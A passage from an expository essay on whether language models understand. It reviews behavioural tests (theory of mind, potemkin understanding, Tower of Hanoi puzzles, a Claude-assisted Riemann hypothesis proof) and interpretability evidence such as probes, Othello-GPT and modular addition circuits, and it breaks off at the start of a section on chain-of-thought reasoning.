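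A later study by Pi and colleagues supports a different explanation. Many of the errors disappeared when they spelled out what the changes meant, for instance that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. The model still had to work out what the person would believe after seeing the popcorn, so many of its errors seem to have come from overlooking how transparent bags work rather than from being unable to represent beliefs.

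Newer tests still show a gap between recognising what someone believes and using that information. A model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then predict that she will put it back on the shelf. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 27.5% of those about behaviour and judgement. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the models. The researchers could close part of it, which suggests that the models had at least some of the necessary ability but weren't using it.

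### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. A small set of well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

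They define this formally. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if a person or model accepts *x* as a correct use of a concept and 0 if they reject it, and let *f*\* give the correct verdicts. A keystone *S* is a minimal set of cases such that any person whose *f* matches *f*\* on all of *S* also matches it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its *f* matches *f*\* on *S* but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with no village behind them.

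The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they made the following mistakes:

- They misjudged whether something was an example of the concept about 27% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The paper reports this result as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.
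- They failed 40% of the time when they had to write an example that met certain conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, failing 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL did worst, failing 62% of the time.
- They also failed 40% of the time when they had to edit something so that it became, or stopped being, an example.

GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers measured such contradictions by having models write an example or a non-example of a concept and later asking them which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes a chain of thought before answering, did so less than 2% of the time, though a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

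A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The models still understood something, since they wrote suitable examples 60% of the time, which is hard to do by luck. The formal definition also treats understanding as all or nothing, so a single slip would make a model's understanding "potemkin". But people who can define the sunk cost fallacy don't always spot it in an argument. Mancoridis and colleagues answer this concern with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but scores from people on the same tasks would be more convincing.

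Other researchers have found the same gap in mathematics. In *CORE* (2025), models that had failed an exercise could usually still state the concept it depended on. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated the rational root theorem, which lists the fractions that could solve certain equations.

Good performance can also hide a confused picture of the subject. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the potemkin study, and colleagues trained a model on directions around Manhattan. The Harvard Gazette reports that its directions were accurate 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the model's map from its output, they found roads that don't exist and routes that leapt across Central Park.

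### Eight disks and a boat

Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

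"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared models that write a chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the chain of thought helped on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models began to write less before answering, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

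Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. Another puzzle involved actors and their agents crossing a river, where no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, it has no solution, but the researchers had counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that models sometimes stop listing the Tower of Hanoi moves on purpose, explaining that the pattern continues and the full answer would be too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, with writing most of the reply.

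Shojaee and colleagues then removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but answered that models had mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also found that with eight disks, models usually made their first mistake at around move 40, long before they could have run out of space. Lawsen estimated that the models had room to write out solutions for about 12 disks. A model asked for a program might simply remember one, because solutions to this puzzle are common. Shojaee and colleagues compare using a program to a student using software for a calculation that the exam was supposed to test.

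Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that lack of space doesn't explain the early mistakes. But a sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts.

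Later studies found that real errors aren't independent. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. The length of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty. Gemini easily solved river puzzles with a boat for two, including the kind that the earlier models had failed to solve, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

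Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the method for a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and looked at which moves they got wrong. The models got most moves right almost every time, but a few wrong more than half the time. The hard moves were largely different for each model, so the difficulty was not in the puzzle itself. Taking a vote among repeated attempts didn't help with these moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Having the model plan eight moves ahead did help. GPT-5.2 could also make some of the hard moves if it had just made a few correct moves, but not if it had to start with the hard ones.

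Newer models can carry out longer procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many simple steps a model could carry out, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100 while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A program split the task into single moves and used votes to catch errors, so the success belongs to the program as well as the model. Even so, these studies suggest that the original failures came more from difficulty carrying out a long procedure reliably than from an inability to reason about the puzzle.

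### Mistakes that people make too

"All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." Many people accept this argument because they know the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Horses need water too, so the same reasoning would prove that horses are flowers. Psychologists call this a content effect, which means that what an argument is about affects how well people judge its logic.

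The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong. They do much better when the rule is that nobody under age may drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. Given a beer drinker of unknown age and a 16-year-old with an unknown drink, they check both.

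Millière and Buckner report that in 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models. The models reasoned more accurately when the content agreed with the logic, and made errors similar to people's when the two conflicted. They were also less confident about problems that took people longer to answer.

We don't conclude from people's mistakes on the Wason task that people can't reason, so the same mistakes don't show that models can't. But the shared mistakes aren't strong evidence that models reason as people do, because models learned from text written by people who make these mistakes and may have picked them up there.

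### When does a mistake show that an ability is missing?

A mistake is good evidence that an ability is missing when a simple shortcut explains both the successes and the failures. The horse Clever Hans was right when he could see somebody who knew the answer and wrong when he couldn't, so his answers could be explained without assuming he knew arithmetic. Similarly, a model that always chose the right verb form after "The key to the cabinet" and the wrong one after "The key to the cabinets" would be matching the verb to the nearest noun.

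Most of the failures described above don't fit such a simple explanation. An explanation of transparent bags helped the models that failed Ullman's test, whereas no hint about arithmetic would have helped Hans. A system can benefit from a hint that doesn't give away the answer only if it can work out the rest itself. GPT-5.2 also had trouble with moves that it could make in other circumstances, which is better evidence of an unreliable ability than of no ability.

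Some mistakes depend on knowledge. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered technical definitions to make them wrong and asked models whether they were correct. Every model accepted 69 of the altered definitions. One definition described backup parts that stay switched off until a primary part fails, and the altered version left out which part has to fail. Both models that reasoned before answering accepted 78 definitions that at least one simpler model rejected, and in cases like this one they seem to have filled in the missing words. A careless engineer might make the same mistake, because filling in those words requires knowing something about backup systems.

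Mitchell calls the abilities of current AI "jagged", because a system can do one task very well and fail at another that seems similar. In people, skill at one task is a better guide to skill at related ones. She argues that these failures show that any models of the world AI systems have are not like ours. Such unevenness is a good reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a medical exam can do everything else a doctor does, but it is not a reason to conclude that the model doesn't think. Mitchell describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence", and the tests she wants to borrow were designed for babies and animals, which fail many tasks that adults find easy.

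### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where it equals zero lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the conjecture he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

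Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Somebody also has to check that the proof proves the right statement. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it did, and that it relied on no unproved assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

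Claude could not have retrieved this proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. It could have reused known methods, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them in a way that worked. It also could not have succeeded by exploiting a cue, as Hans did, because Lean accepts only valid steps. Lean's error messages can help a system correct a failed attempt, but the system must still choose which idea to try next.

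Luck isn't a plausible explanation either. In principle, a program could find the proof without any understanding by writing every possible text and having Lean check each one. This is the mathematical counterpart of Block's machine and is just as impossible in practice, because there are far too many possible texts. Whatever found the proof must have been very good at choosing which steps to try.

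Some of those choices were Alpöge's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the proof.

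That admission makes the proof better evidence about Claude, because Alpöge's understanding can't explain the steps he doesn't yet follow. If he had understood every step, his understanding could explain the whole achievement, and we could treat Claude as a fast assistant. The proof is still the joint work of Alpöge, Claude and Lean, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician to choose the approach.

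We can know that the proof is correct without knowing whether Claude understands it. Lean's kernel applies formal rules to symbols, much as Searle did in the Chinese room, and this requires no knowledge of what a prime number is. The proof would be equally correct if a person or a random accident had produced it. A person can also publish a correct proof without fully understanding it, as Alpöge did. In International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands this one.

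Simple programs have also proved open conjectures. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, by mechanically deriving equations from other equations. A new proof is therefore not enough to show understanding. But EQP could do only this kind of algebra, while Claude can also discuss a contract or repair a program. The method that Alpöge and Claude found also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of similar functions. Earlier that year, in September, OpenAI's agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Part of understanding is using facts correctly in new cases, and using what is known to solve unsolved problems is an extreme example of this.

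To learn more, an examiner could question Claude about the proof, as Turing's examiner questioned the author of the sonnet. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that resembles Riemann's in important ways but has zeros away from the line. The examiner could ask where the proof would fail for that function. Lean's kernel can't explain that, but a mathematician who understood the proof could. A good explanation from Claude would be evidence that it understands the proof too.

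## What kind of information processing would amount to understanding?

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm up. When the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. The thermostat processes information, since it turns an input, the temperature, into an output through an internal step, but very few people would say that it thinks. If language models think or understand, it must be because of the kind of information processing they do, not merely because they process information.

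### Two meanings of "information"

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined the quantity of information in a message by how improbable the message is. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the heating is on half the time, learning that it is on gives you one bit. If it is on an eighth of the time, learning that it is on gives you three. The subject of the message doesn't affect this quantity. The answers to "Would you like tea?" and "Will the bridge hold?" each carry one bit if yes and no are equally likely. Morris and colleagues found that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which measures the amount of information stored, not its content.

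In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske was interested in information *about* something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains this idea with smoke, which carries information about fire because the two reliably occur together, and with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age.

Suppose a room is cold half the time, and the switch in its broken thermostat opens and closes at random, so that it is also closed half the time. Finding the switch closed gives you one bit of information in Shannon's sense, but none about the room. Shannon's theory can also measure how much information one thing gives you about another. This is their mutual information, the uncertainty about one minus the uncertainty that remains once you know the other. The broken switch gives you 1 − 1 = 0 bits about whether the room is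 cold, and a perfect one gives you 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Carrying information about something is not enough for thought, because so many things do it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't know how old it is. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a very weak sense of "representation" in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Your heart rate, for example, represents how excited you are. In this sense every neural network represents its input, even before training. A network with random weights turns "key" and "keys" into different numbers, so its internal state carries information about which word it received.

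### Three conditions for representation

Philosophers usually want more from a representation than this. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions from theories of how brains represent things and adapts them to language models:

- **Information.** The internal state carries information about a property of the input.
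- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The third condition matters because we want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun.

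Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition. Philosophers disagree about the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success, so accuracy and error explain nothing on their own. Even if that is right, when a system's mistakes match a wrong internal value, the match is useful evidence that the system depends on that value.

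The thermostat meets all three conditions for having representations. The strip's shape carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses it to control the heating. If somebody puts a hot lamp under the strip, it bends as though the room were warm, and the heating stays off even if the room is cold. So having representations can't be enough for thought. Thought also involves combining ideas to judge, infer or decide, and the strip holds only a single value that works a single switch. We need to know whether a system has representations, what they represent and what the system can do with them.

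### Finding a subject's number

A model that completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" by tracking the subject needs an internal state indicating that "keys" is plural. Researchers look for such a state with a probe, a small separate program trained to predict a property of the text from the model's internal numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "plural" if the total is high enough.

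Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. On sentences where the network went on to choose the right verb, their best probe correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural 91% of the time, averaged over the words of the sentence.

A successful probe shows that a model's internal states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore describes probing as setting an upper limit on the relevant information a model could use. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, add that a complicated probe may learn to work out the property even if the model hasn't. This is possible because the internal states usually preserve most of the original sentence.

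A probe can also rely on patterns that are absent from other kinds of sentence. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), researchers trained a small model on verb agreement alone. One probe could partly recover the number of distracting nouns in a sentence from the model's internal states, but it failed badly on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was at least 99% accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

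### Erasing the number, and reversing it

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change it and see what happens. Suppose, to simplify, that the model's internal state at the word "keys" is the pair (3, 5), where a positive first number means plural and a negative one means singular. Changing the state to (0, 5) erases the grammatical number, and changing it to (−3, 5) reverses it. A real state has hundreds of numbers or more, and a property usually corresponds to a direction that mixes many of them. The calculation is then

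*h*′ = *h* − *αλb*,

where *h* is the original state, *b* is a direction of length 1, and *λ* is how far *h* extends along it. Setting *α* to 1 erases the property and setting it to 2 reverses it.

Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT. They trained a probe to tell singular from plural, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no simple probe could tell them apart. BERT then got much worse at choosing between forms such as "goes" and "go". The drop in accuracy was greatest in the layers where erasing had removed the most information.

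BERT could have done worse simply because the researchers had broken it, so they checked for this. BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs. When the researchers removed the verb directions from the subject's internal state, BERT did about as well as before. Erasing number from the subject hurt performance only in the first eight of BERT's twelve layers, and erasing it from the position of the verb hurt performance only in the later ones, so the information seems to travel from the noun to the verb.

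Reversing the subject's number is a more demanding test. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave BERT sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the verb hidden. BERT ranked the right verb above the wrong one 91.7% of the time. After they reversed the number, it ranked the wrong verb higher 84.6% of the time. A model that had only lost the information would have been right about half the time. To get the largest effect, they set *α* to 5, which would turn the 3 into −12 in the simplified example. This did not harm BERT's predictions of words that have no number, such as prepositions, whereas changing as many randomly chosen directions made those predictions far worse.

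Newer models work in a similar way. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, examined six models, from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, a single direction controlled verb agreement, and the directions corresponded closely across models that different companies had trained on different text. Reversing the direction made the models write singular verbs for plural subjects and plural verbs for singular ones in whole passages of free text.

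### Wrong values and wrong verbs

Giulianelli and colleagues also looked at the sentences their network got wrong. On these, the best probe identified the grammatical number correctly 65% of the time, compared with 91% when the network was right. In sentences with a distracting noun, the probes did worse than chance after that noun, as we would expect if the network's memory now held the wrong number. The problem often began at the subject, before the distracting noun appeared.

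After the network had processed the subject, the researchers adjusted its state slightly towards the correct grammatical number and let it carry on. The proportion of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had slightly preferred "suggest", but with the correction it clearly preferred "suggests". Many errors remained, so a wrong number at the subject doesn't explain all of them. But the experiment gives a reason, beyond the wrong verbs themselves, to say that the network sometimes *misrepresented* the subject. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly uses misrepresentation to explain why a network that compares two inputs might give the wrong answer when it represents different inputs as the same.

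Together, the experiments show that several kinds of network represent whether the subject is singular or plural, use this to choose the verb, and can represent it incorrectly. This is better evidence of how they handle grammar than a list of correct verbs would be. It isn't much evidence of thought, because a thermostat also has one value that controls one choice.

### A board that the model never saw

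In the board game Othello, a player must place each disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so you can't read the colour of the disc on each square directly from a list of the moves.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the model learned to produce almost only legal moves. It did so even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training, about a quarter of all possible games, so it can't have been looking those games up.

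Li and colleagues trained probes to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Simple probes did badly, but more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. That left open whether the complicated probes were computing the state of the board themselves rather than reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes are almost perfectly accurate when trained to identify "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so this is a more useful way for it to record the board.

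Both teams edited the model's internal representation of the board, for example by changing a disc's colour, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. Li compared this to a crow that has listened to people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal ones. Somebody finds seeds on its perch laid out like the current board and rearranges them, and the crow then calls a move that fits the new arrangement.

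A sceptic can reply that a climate model contains jet streams that a program could find in its numbers, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is easy to decode, that its layout resembles the real board's, and that it causes the model's moves. The evidence about layout is uncertain, since Li found a weaker version of the same pattern in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Causation is the best of the three answers, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because editing the jet stream in a climate model would also change the forecast.

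Unlike the thermostat, Othello-GPT has many representations and must combine them, because whether a move is legal depends on several squares in a row. A version trained on expert games also took account of distant squares that didn't affect whether the move was legal, as a player thinking about strategy would. This is closer to holding and combining ideas about something, although the model's world consists of only 64 squares, each with three possible states.

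### One board or many small rules?

Later work made Othello-GPT's computation look less tidy. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model uses many local rules side by side. One rule updates particular squares only when somebody plays on A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and make edge moves more likely towards the end, when they are more common. Nanda's team also found that the model relies less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves, when so few options remain that a cruder method is enough.

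Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the model whose directions around Manhattan were nearly always right but whose map contained impossible streets. It performed badly when the researchers forced it to take detours, which would have been easy with a correct map.

These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because a collection of local rules can still produce a board that probes can decode and researchers can edit. But they change what we should expect in new cases. A rule about A4 is a correct fragment of the rules of Othello, and a model with a complete set of such fragments would always play legally. But the model has to learn each fragment separately, and any it has missed will cause errors that a single general rule would not. Othello-GPT is somewhere between the two extremes of the falling-object programs, LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

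### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in grades, and that researchers have found mechanisms for three of them. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how things connect.

The first grade is *conceptual* understanding, which connects different appearances of the same thing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the internal states of their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongly active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in different languages, but only weakly active for other bridges. When they fixed its activity at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrongly answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore both carried information about the bridge and affected what the model wrote.

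The second is *state-of-the-world* understanding, which connects concepts into facts that could have been otherwise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. Such facts seem to depend mainly on layers that respond to one active direction by activating others, so the direction for "Golden Gate Bridge" activates the one for "San Francisco". Beckmann and Queloz also put Othello-GPT in this category because it updates its representation of the board as the game changes.

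*Principled* understanding, the third grade, replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them. The main example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers around a circle, as on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 hours past a full turn. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its score on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

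The researchers worked out how it did this. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *a*/113 of a full circle, and adds two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

The network then scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the sum. With one circle, 13 would score 1 and its neighbours 12 and 14 would score 0.998, a difference too small to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. By switching off parts of the network, the researchers showed that this mechanism produced the answers and that the memorised answers had gradually faded.

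People who look for a particular mechanism may find it because they were looking for it. Schiffman's method doesn't require guessing the mechanism in advance, and it recovered rotations from three other networks trained on sums of this kind.

It is less clear whether the adding network understands anything. A pocket calculator also applies a general rule to sums it has never been given before, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its rule from examples. But it can't do anything else with the rule, such as explain it or use it to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days. People who understand addition can do these things. If that flexibility is part of understanding, the circles are at most one component of understanding.

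Beckmann and Queloz call the network's understanding "crystallised" because training has fixed it in the weights. "Fluid" understanding would mean finding a new principle when a new problem arises. They thought models were much weaker at this, based on puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that a model can now do something like this, but the evidence is behavioural and doesn't show which mechanisms were responsible.

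### Several mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses several at the same time. One estimates the total at about 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

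Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general procedures. They compare its answer to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated these mechanisms by removing the weights that matter only for a few inputs and keeping those that matter for many. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given.

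A model's stored knowledge can also override a mechanism that works correctly. Researchers studying arguments with two premises found a circuit, a small part of a model that performs a definite task, which handles the arguments' logical form correctly whatever they are about. For example, if all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution, it follows that some apples are institutions. But the model is less likely to accept this argument than one in which apples are edible fruits and edible fruits are fruits.

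People make the same mistake, as the argument about roses and water showed. The circuit is evidence that the model can follow an argument's form but doesn't do so consistently. From its answers alone, we might have concluded that it can't, and that it only judges whether the conclusion sounds true. Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of mechanisms is still a reason to trust models less than people, because people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. People often don't do this, but Beckmann and Queloz are right that we can't tell from a high score which mechanisms produced it.

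### Probes for truth

If a probe could detect whether a model's internal state represents a sentence as true, we could learn what the model takes to be true without relying on its output. Researchers have trained such probes on true and false sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and the probes classify other sentences of the same type with high accuracy.

In 2023 the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two of these methods on simple negations, such as "Paris is not in France", and found that the probes failed to generalise. The probes had detected something other than truth, possibly how strongly the words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not in France" as in the true sentence "Paris is in France", so a probe that measured association would classify both sentences as true.

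This result leaves open the possibility that models have an internal representation of truth that those probes hadn't found. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for saying that a model represents beliefs. The representation should be accurate, and it should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true. It should also work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it.

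Another method has given false positives too. To find directions like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal states down into a few active features at a time. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method can find features that seem meaningful in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore have to test a feature with a plausible label the same way as grammatical number, by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

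### How much can researchers explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that researchers had great hopes for it in 2023, when they broke a tiny model down into features, including one for God. By 2024 and 2025 they had found that different teams' feature maps of the same model didn't match, and that a feature with a label like "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who did much to explain Othello-GPT and the adding network, described his team's shift to practical problems with current models.

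Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more hopeful. *I Can See Everything*, an essay about his claims, quotes his estimate, based on preliminary checks, that roughly 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough, while a number of interpretability researchers thought it was just good work. Another essay, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, calls interpretability "very far from being solved". Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

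In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success translating internal activity into words. Anthropic describes training Claude to turn its own internal states into readable text. This could reveal much more than a probe, which detects only what researchers trained it to detect. But the translation is also a language model's output and may be fluent but wrong, so researchers also need to check it against what the model does.

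Researchers can explain only parts of what large models do, so failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it is absent. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their own method can show that BERT uses a direction for some purpose but can never rule out that use.

### What looking inside adds

Evidence from inside a model can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. A model could make legal Othello moves because it tracks the board or because it has a good enough set of statistical habits. Editing the model's internal representation of the board distinguishes these explanations, because a model that didn't use the representation would play as before. A change in its moves is therefore likely if it tracks the board and unlikely if it relies on habits, while another hundred legal moves would be about equally likely either way.

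But we cannot determine by experiment what understanding consists in. Each of the main findings is evidence of understanding only if a particular theory of understanding is correct.

| Finding | Evidence of understanding if understanding consists in |
|---|---|
| BERT uses the subject's number to choose a verb | having the right internal states and using them |
| Othello-GPT's moves depend on an internal board | having an internal model that matches the situation and guides action |
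| One direction in Claude responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages | having concepts, where a state's causes and effects make it the concept it is |
| A network adds by rotating around circles | following a general principle instead of recalling cases |

Functionalists can accept any of these theories, since all of them concern what a state does. Searle would have rejected them all, because he could have followed BERT's calculations by hand, reversed the subject's grammatical number and watched the verb change without knowing that the symbols were about keys. Someone who thinks understanding requires felt experience won't be persuaded either, because none of the experiments tests for it.

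Whether patchwork rules are evidence against understanding also depends on what understanding is. If it requires one coherent model of a subject, the impossible streets show that the Manhattan network didn't understand the city, no matter how good its directions were. If understanding is an ability, the streets matter only because they lead to failures, such as the network's trouble with detours.

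People who hold an ability-based account still have a reason to look inside a network, because no test can cover every case. The 113-hour clock has 12,769 possible sums. If we have only seen the network get a thousand of them right, we have to guess about the rest, but finding the five circles lets us explain why those should come out right too. Nobody has found such a compact mechanism behind a model's advice about contracts, so we still have to judge that advice by testing the model on contracts it hasn't seen.

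## Is a model's written reasoning a record of thinking?

Many language models now write a chain of thought, or CoT, before they answer. It often reads like a person working through a problem, with remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". If it records how the model reaches its answer, we could learn about that process by reading the text, without probing or editing the model's internal states.

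### What writing the steps does

A language model produces each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it has to write something. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the result becomes part of the input and the next pass can start from it.

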